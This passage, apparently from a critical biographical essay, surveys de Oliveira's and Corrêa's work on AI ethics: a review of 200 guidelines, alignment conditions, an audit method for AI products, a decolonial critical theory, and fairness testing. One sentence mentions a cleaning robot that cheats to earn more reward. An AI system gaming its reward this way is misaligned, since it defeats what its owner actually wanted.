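A third joint paper from 2020 was on democratising the governance of AI. Corrêa and de Oliveira then joined nine others in a much larger study of the principles for AI that governments, companies and other organisations had already proposed. They posted it in June 2022 as *Worldwide AI Ethics*, and the journal *Patterns* published it the following year. Corrêa is the first author and lead contact, and de Oliveira is the last of the eleven authors, so he is better described as a co-author than as the study's leader.

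For *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues took most of their documents from two public collections, of 167 and 90 entries. They removed duplicates and searched the web for more documents, which gave them 200 from 37 countries, written in English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. According to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*, the documents date from 2014 to 2022. Team members each read a share of the documents and recorded who had issued each one, which principles it contained and how it defined them. One member then checked the whole sample. The team merged similar principles, kept those with more than ten mentions, and counted recurring phrases to write a definition of each.

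This left 17 principles. The team counts reliability, safety and trustworthiness as one principle, which appears in 78% of the documents. The others in the top five are transparency, justice, accountability and privacy, while labour rights, sustainability and truthfulness are among the least common. Priorities varied by type of institution. Transparency appears in 89.5% of government documents, reliability in 87.5% of corporate ones and fairness in 88.2% of those from civil society organisations. Governments and companies each produced 24% of the sample.

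Few of the documents included means of enforcement. About 98% contained non-binding guidelines, only 4.5% proposed binding law (a document could do both), and 2% offered practical tools. The sample was also geographically uneven, with 58 documents from the United States, three from Brazil and one from all of Africa. The team attributes part of this imbalance to the languages it worked in and to its focus on guidelines, since a search for AI guidelines would miss the data protection laws that 17 African Union states already had.

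The number 17 depends on how the researchers grouped the principles. An earlier review by Anna Jobin and colleagues found 11 in 84 documents, and one by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues found eight in 36. Documents can also use the same word for different requirements. One defines fairness as economic opportunity for everyone and another as the absence of unjust harm, and a few make users or even algorithms accountable as well as developers. The study is most useful as a record of which principles institutions were willing to endorse. It can't show that the principles are right, and de Oliveira made the same complaint about engineers' codes of conduct.

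### Corrêa's thesis

In 2024 Corrêa completed a doctorate awarded jointly by PUCRS and the University of Bonn (Bonn record of Kluge Corrêa, 2024, *Dynamic Normativity*). De Oliveira supervised the thesis with Michael Schulz, but the work and its argument are Corrêa's. One PUCRS record lists de Oliveira as adviser and Schulz as co-adviser (Corrêa, 2024), and the other lists both as advisers (Corrêa, 2024, *Dynamic normativity*).

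In *Dynamic Normativity*, Corrêa (2024) sets out two groups of conditions for aligning AI systems that learn from data. The necessary conditions are philosophical and concern whether alignment is permissible at all. According to MAI Alignment, whose reading group Corrêa addressed in April 2025, these conditions include assumptions about what intelligence is, and the claims that intentions drive human behaviour, that intentions come from people's preferences about what ought to happen, and that those preferences leave observable traces in the environment. Corrêa told the group that philosophers may well reject these conditions.

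The sufficient conditions are closer to engineering. Developers should combine human preferences coherently despite uncertainty about them, build the result into the system's training objective, and add safeguards against unintended effects. The first task is close to the subject of *Metanormativity*. Corrêa also applied the framework to language models, so by 2024 he was working within the learning-based approach that *Dynamic Models* had criticized as inadequate.

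Corrêa's central claim is that any learning-based process that can't meet both sets of conditions will fail. This is an odd use of "sufficient". Meeting a sufficient condition guarantees success, but a process that doesn't meet it can still succeed unless the condition is also necessary. The reading group proposed treating the conditions as philosophical assumptions and practical guidelines, which is more sensible. It also noticed that the companies behind large language models already do roughly what the guidelines recommend, yet alignment isn't solved. A system can learn only from preferences people have already expressed, and they may not yet have any about situations that AI will create.

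### RAIES and RAIP

De Oliveira coordinates two research projects on AI ethics, the Network for Ethical and Safe AI (RAIES) and the Responsible AI Platform (RAIP). FAPERGS, the research funding agency of Rio Grande do Sul, supports RAIES through a programme for networks in strategic technologies, opened in 2021. According to a profile from the American University of Paris, his state-funded work on AI ethics runs from 2022 to 2026. RAIP was under way by May 2023, with funding from CNPq and AI2, a scheme involving the software association Softex and Brazil's science ministry.

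Both projects are based at PUCRS, in its School of Humanities and in NAVI, an AI hub in the university's technology park. They worked alongside the AIRES chapter that Corrêa led, and together the three promoted a colloquium in May 2023 with more than fifty speakers from 13 countries. In the introduction to the resulting book, *Bioética, Neuroética e Ética de IA*, de Oliveira and his co-editor Jair Tauchen write that they wanted to strengthen research on AI ethics, contribute to the regulation of AI in Brazil, and bring start-ups and established companies into discussion with academics.

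The colloquium grew out of a series on bioethics that PUCRS had run since 2000. Its title included neuroethics from 2015 and AI ethics from December 2021. The edited volumes of 2019 and 2020 were on bioethics and neuroethics, and the 2022 volume added AI ethics in a "post-pandemic world". The RAIES grant helped pay for the 548-page volume published in 2023, but only seven of its 23 chapters have AI in the title. They include one on alignment, two on feminism and AI, and de Oliveira's own on a decolonial critical theory of AI, a project he developed further from 2024. Other chapters are about aphasia in Cuba and the medieval philosopher John Buridan. The book is a fair record of the broad colloquium but shows less about what the network achieved.

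*Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (Corrêa, Santos and colleagues, 2024) is a better example of the network's work. Six of its eight authors, including de Oliveira, give RAIES as an affiliation. The paper presents a method for checking AI products, intended to turn the 17 principles from the guidelines review into something a developer could use. The team designed the first version around Brazilian law.

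Suppose a company wants to sell schools a program that predicts which pupils will drop out. A preliminary questionnaire shows that the program uses personal data about children, so the company must complete surveys on privacy and on the protection of children and adolescents. Other surveys cover discrimination and consumer rights. Each question bears on at least three principles, and an answer can raise the estimated impact on them, leave it unchanged, or lower it if the company has taken precautions. The score for each principle is its total divided by the maximum possible, and it determines whether the impact is rated low, intermediate or high.

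The paper proposes that an independent ethics board with members from several disciplines, rather than the score, decide whether the product is acceptable. The authors object to fully automating ethical judgments. The developer then receives recommendations explaining why a principle matters, what the product should do to respect it, and how to achieve this with available tools. More serious impacts call for stricter measures. The authors released the materials openly along with a simple demonstration, but left the design of the board to others.

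The theory behind the method comes from Rahel Jaeggi, a critical theorist who sees ways of life as sets of practices for solving problems. Families, for example, went from large rural households to small urban ones as economic conditions changed, and people's expectations of family life changed too. In this process, which the paper calls "dynamic normativity", people find out whether a solution is valid by seeing whether it resolves the problem in practice. Jaeggi offers a way to criticise a practice by the standards already present in it, without appealing to a universal rule or accepting whatever a culture does.

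The method measures a product against the expectations of the AI ethics field, which it takes mainly from the 200 guidelines. This is a difficulty because governments and companies wrote nearly half of them, and only three came from Brazil. Brazilian law partly corrects for this by shaping the survey questions, but it doesn't change the list of principles. The low counts for labour rights and sustainability give a critical theorist reason to ask whether the institutions that wrote the guidelines left out anything inconvenient for them.

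## A critical theory of AI from Brazil, 2024 to 2026

In his own work on AI from 2024, de Oliveira turned to the people and countries that such guidelines tend to leave out. In *A decolonial critical theory of artificial intelligence*, de Oliveira (2024) argues that Brazil and the rest of Latin America can use AI to become more democratic and equal, but that they need a theory of power to do it. He calls the theory decolonial because it opposes hierarchies of power and knowledge that have outlasted colonial rule. For example, Brazil has been independent since 1822, but Black and brown people still make up most of its poor.

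### Democracy and digital inclusion

De Oliveira's argument starts from the state of Brazilian democracy. Brazil's 21-year military dictatorship ended in 1985, and the country adopted its present constitution in 1988. He cites *The Economist*'s Democracy Index for 2020, which classed Brazil as a "flawed democracy", with regular elections and basic liberties but low political participation and governance problems. He concludes that democratisation is unfinished and that digital technology can contribute to it.

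He then argues that Latin America remains excluded from debates about AI ethics, even though Brazilian institutions already rely on AI. The land transport agency uses it to predict daily traffic on federal highways, federal banks use it for facial recognition and fraud prevention, and the Supreme Court uses it to sort cases and search for precedents. "Excluded" is a little strong, since three of the 200 guidelines in the review he co-wrote came from Brazil, but people outside Brazil write most of the principles for these systems.

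Inequality makes the problem worse. De Oliveira reports that a quarter of Brazilians, over 52 million people, live in poverty, and that Black and brown people make up more than 72% of those in poverty. He also cites a Gini coefficient of 89 out of 100 as evidence of income concentration, but that Credit Suisse figure measures wealth, which is nearly always more unequal than income.

De Oliveira takes the idea of intersectionality from the American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. Disadvantages based on race and sex combine, so Black women can face discrimination that neither Black men nor white women face. Crenshaw recommended starting with the people who are worst off on several counts, because removing their obstacles would also help those who face only one. De Oliveira extends the idea to class and the environment. He calls his goal "intersectional egalitarianism" and argues that Brazil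 should pursue it through digital inclusion.

He hardly discusses digital inclusion, though it is crucial to this argument. The term appears in the abstract and introduction, but his section on equality doesn't cover internet access, devices or training. The omission matters because he also endorses Habermas's warning about the power of large internet companies, and he thinks people are now easier to manipulate en masse even though they have more information than ever. A smartphone that gave a poor family access to public services would also expose them to that manipulation.

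### Technologies of power

To explain how a technology can both help people and control them, de Oliveira goes back to Foucault. Foucault described discipline, which trains individuals in places such as schools and prisons, and biopolitics, which manages the life and health of whole populations. He also traced "pastoral" power to the Christian church, where a pastor looks after the flock and each member, and has to know their secrets to do so. De Oliveira wants to connect these forms of power with "techniques of the self", the exercises by which people change their own thoughts and conduct.

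He gives few examples from AI, but we can imagine a job applicant who rewrites her CV to suit a screening program. After a few rejections, she starts choosing courses and hobbies with the program in mind. Nobody ordered her to do this, and an audit of the program's accuracy would miss it. A survey might miss it too, if she had come to see the changes as self-improvement.

Herbert Marcuse, of the Frankfurt School's first generation, thought that modern technology had fused with domination. Habermas replied that it could serve a more democratic society if people used it according to democratic values. De Oliveira is closer to Habermas, but he wants to add Foucault's account of how technology shapes its users. He also draws on Martin Saar's reading of Spinoza, in which power makes collective action possible and turns into domination when a few people hold it.

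He admits that Foucault has no theory of normativity. Foucault can therefore help us describe what the screening program does to the applicant, but he can't show that it is wrong. Habermas made roughly this objection in 1985.

### Aligning AI with social norms

De Oliveira proposes that researchers confine value alignment to moral values and study the social norms behind those values naturalistically, with help from neuroscience. He follows H. Peyton Young in treating norms as customary rules that coordinate people's behaviour. For example, people join the back of a queue because they expect others to do the same and to object to anyone who doesn't. Researchers can observe such expectations, and perhaps the brain processes involved, without first deciding whether queueing is right. De Oliveira thinks nobody can explain moral values without such norms.

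Restricting alignment to moral values leaves out much of what engineers mean by the term. The cleaning robot that cheats to earn more reward has failed to do what its owner wanted, but that failure isn't a mistake about a moral value. De Oliveira also asks what makes a value moral but doesn't answer, so a developer who accepted the restriction couldn't apply it.

The naturalistic part has a worse problem. The silence about racism in Afro-Brazilian families, which de Oliveira had discussed in 2009, counts as a social norm under Young's definition because people keep to it and expect others to. A machine that learned Brazilian norms accurately would learn to keep quiet about racism too. He obviously doesn't want that, but to rule it out he needs a standard that doesn't come from observing norms.

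Some practical requirements do follow from the article. De Oliveira cites research by Alessandra Angelucci and colleagues on a paradox in AI development, in which the people a system affects least have the most influence over how it works. Suppose Brazil's social security institute wants a program to flag suspicious benefit claims. A developer who took the paradox seriously would involve claimants, including poor Black women, in the design and check the program's error rate for these women separately. A regulator would ask how people without a smartphone can make a claim, and how much electricity and water the system uses.

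De Oliveira doesn't spell out these steps or give a procedure for handling disagreement. Seth Baum, whose work he assigned to his students that year, points out that anyone who wants to build society's values into AI must decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Claimants may want quick payments while taxpayers want fewer fraudulent ones, and a service that reaches everybody may use more electricity. De Oliveira doesn't rank class, gender, race and environment, and he sets no threshold at which a regulator should reject a system. He and his RAIES colleagues proposed surveys and an ethics board the same year, which are much closer to a procedure.

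### Is AI ethics a critical theory?

The philosopher Rosalie Waelen had argued in 2022 that AI ethics already resembles a critical theory, since it too aims to change society and emancipate people. She sorts the usual AI principles by the kind of power they concern. Some increase people's "power to" do things. Transparency, for instance, gives people more control by letting them know how a program reached a decision about them. Justice and accountability protect people against the "power over" them that individuals and institutions hold.

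Critics had complained that AI principles were too abstract and lacked a common aim, and Waelen offers emancipation and empowerment as that aim. She also recommends a power analysis, in which researchers ask how a technology limits people's freedom or agency instead of using a checklist. For example, a school's facial recognition system for taking attendance might pass a privacy check because the parents consented. Researchers doing a power analysis would also ask whether the parents could realistically have refused.

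De Oliveira agrees with Waelen that the common principles of AI ethics concern empowerment and protection. But he objects that she equates the field with critical theory, "as if political theory were reducible to applied ethics", and he thinks neither has dealt successfully with power and emancipation for the most oppressed.

This is only partly fair. Waelen wants ethicists to borrow from critical theory because lists of principles neglect the social and political context. She doesn't claim that ethics can replace political theory. And if critical theory has also failed the oppressed, that failure can't distinguish it from AI ethics. De Oliveira could have objected instead that Waelen's notion of power is too broad. A patient's right to informed consent is a "power to", so medical ethics would also count as a critical theory. Critical theorists also try to explain why some groups dominate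 others, for example through colonialism or capitalism, and a list of AI principles contains no such explanation.

Waelen doesn't appear to have replied. Her 2023 dissertation, *The power of computer vision*, applied the approach to software that analyses images and videos, but it predates de Oliveira's article. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) suggests a possible defence, that some critics judge one kind of AI ethics by the goals of another. For example, a checklist for developers may be perfectly good without a theory of colonialism. By 2025 de Oliveira was describing his work as following Waelen in bringing the two fields together, though he still refused to equate them.

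He also taught the dispute in a graduate seminar at PUCRS with Camila Palhares Barbosa in the second half of 2024. According to the syllabus, *Introduction to Neurophilosophy VIII* (de Oliveira and Barbosa, 2024), Barbosa taught Waelen's paper in the second week and de Oliveira taught his own in the third. Students then read about algorithmic injustice, a feminist critique of fairness and Carissa Véliz's argument that algorithms aren't moral agents. The weekly readings don't cover how engineers train models, so the seminar probably prepared students better to criticise AI than to test it.

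### Trust and discrimination

In August 2024 de Oliveira and Marcelo Pasetti, a doctoral student in philosophy at PUCRS with a master's in law, published an article on trust in AI. They start from the *epoché* of Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, which means setting aside your assumptions to describe experience as it appears. For AI, this means asking who trusts a system, who doesn't and why, before attributing distrust to ignorance. They rely heavily on Bran Knowles and colleagues, who argue that distrust among marginalised groups can be a legitimate response to a threat. For example, if the police have repeatedly stopped someone's brother by mistake, that person has reason to distrust facial recognition, even if the vendor reports high accuracy.

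Pasetti and de Oliveira distinguish direct discrimination, in which people are treated worse because of a characteristic such as race, from indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage. They also stress that discrimination can be intersectional, meaning that it involves a combination of characteristics. This matters a great deal when testing software, such as a loan program that wrongly refuses some people who would repay.

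| Wrongly refused | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 20% |
| White applicants | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 20% |
| Total | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The program refuses Black women three times as often as Black men, yet checks by race alone and by sex alone find no difference. It also refuses white men as often as Black women, which wouldn't be typical, but the example shows why a developer has to test combinations of race and sex.

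Pasetti and de Oliveira want non-discrimination to be a central value in AI systems, but concede that nobody can guarantee it. They recommend wider participation, regular public reports and a way for people to contest decisions, drawing partly on the G7's voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct for advanced AI.

They report two conflicting definitions of fairness but don't resolve the conflict. Under the first, a program is fair if characteristics such as sex and ethnicity don't influence its results. Under the second, fair results may require a different threshold for each group. The second resembles university quotas, which de Oliveira defended in 2009, so one might have expected him to argue for it. The article also contains no interviews or other first-hand accounts of how people experience AI, a weakness it shares with his work on quotas.

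### Reflective equilibrium after the floods

In December 2025 de Oliveira published an article in PUCRS's philosophy journal that does more to provide the missing standard, which he looks for in Rawls's wide reflective equilibrium. This is a better answer to the norm of silence about racism, because people can reject the norm for conflicting with equal respect and with research findings on racism's effects.

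De Oliveira calls reflective equilibrium an "algorithm" and hopes to bring algorithmic models closer to Rawls's. The resemblance is loose, because an algorithm specifies each step, while Rawls lets us decide which to give up when a judgment and a principle conflict. De Oliveira says people have used the method in language models in a "quite problematic" way, but he doesn't describe any such use or explain how a model could do better. His version is best read as a method for the people who govern AI.

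He also endorses the view that AI systems aren't moral agents, since they lack consciousness, intentions and feelings. In 2024 he had suggested, following Spinoza, that physical processes like those in AI could replicate the mind. The two views are compatible if he thinks current systems don't yet replicate it, but he doesn't discuss the point.

De Oliveira answers the worry that the method leads to relativism by comparing the method to Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which researchers keep a theory only until evidence refutes it. The comparison works for the factual parts of a moral theory, such as an assumption that women reason less well than men, which evidence can refute. It is harder to see what observation could refute the claim that a state may sacrifice a few people to save many.

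He provisionally concludes that designers should treat humanity as an end in itself, as Kant required, cultivate democratic virtues, and promote well-being, as utilitarians recommend. He adds that this hybrid is compatible with the four principles of bioethics and with demands for transparency and fairness in AI. It is surprisingly close to the principlism he had long criticised, and he doesn't explain what to do when its elements conflict.

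The main new element is ecofeminism, which the French writer Françoise d'Eaubonne set out in 1974. She held that the oppression of women and the destruction of nature are connected, and that women's liberation was essential to ending both. De Oliveira brings into reflective equilibrium both ecofeminism and feminist work on "situated knowledge", the idea that what people know depends partly on their social position. These additions affect which background theories count as relevant and whose judgments are considered. He also repeats without comment d'Eaubonne's view that overpopulation was one of the two great threats to humanity. This is awkward for a decolonial theorist, since population control has often targeted poor women in countries like Brazil.

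His case is the May 2024 flooding in Rio Grande do Sul, which had left thousands of people still displaced when he wrote. He proposes to start from this concrete injustice and consider its human causes as well as its climatic ones. But he mentions the floods only in the introduction and never applies the method to them.

For example, suppose the state commissions a program to rank flooded households for aid, and the first version ranks them by the value of the registered property they lost. A family with a large house then ranks above a woman who rented a room in an informal settlement and lost the sewing machine she earned her living with. Most of us would help her first, so the principle changes from replacing lost value to restoring people's ability to support themselves. Research might then show that the official registers omit many informal homes, in which case the program would need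 another way to find their residents.

So far Rawls's concern for the worst off is enough. An ecofeminist would add that women do much of the unpaid work of caring for children and sick relatives in shelters, and that the ranking should account for this. She would also ask whether rebuilding on a drained wetland will send the next flood into another neighbourhood. Moving families off the flood plain might protect the wetland but break up their community, and de Oliveira doesn't say how to choose between them.

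### Current projects

De Oliveira presents the 2025 article as a partial result of RAIES, RAIP and a third project, which CNPq funds through his research productivity fellowship. The third project's title translates as "A Decolonial Critical Theory of Technology: Naturalism, Normativity, Artificial Intelligence", so it continues the work on naturalism he began at the Brain Institute. The 2024 and 2025 articles are the best guide to the project's contents.

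INCT-IAS, a national institute for AI and sustainability at PUCRS, is a larger project that grew out of RAIES. According to de Oliveira, it won approval on 20 March 2025 and will run for five years. Its researchers plan to propose public policy guidelines, give developers and companies ethical and legal advice, and offer educational programmes. They want to reduce AI's environmental impact and use AI to protect the environment. De Oliveira cites a government plan that fits the first aim, to invest R$500 million in sustainability and renewable energy for AI.

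The Brazilian government's *Propostas aprovadas pelo mérito dentro da faixa de recursos orçamentários* (2025) includes R$12.1 million for another PUCRS institute of this type, on the genomics of biodiversity. The title, which refers to proposals approved on merit within the available budget, suggests that a proposal could be approved on merit and still get no money. De Oliveira gives no amount for INCT-IAS, so its approval doesn't show that it has funding on this scale.

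Sustainability has also shaped the colloquium series at PUCRS. De Oliveira and Tauchen's *Artificial Intelligence and Sustainability* collects twelve pieces by speakers at the April 2025 meeting, which brought together philosophers, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists. It also includes a contribution by Christine Cuomo, a professor of philosophy and women's studies at the University of Georgia, who gave the keynote at a separate sustainability colloquium that November. The publisher's description refers to the November event in the past tense, so the book probably came out at the end of 2025 or in 2026.
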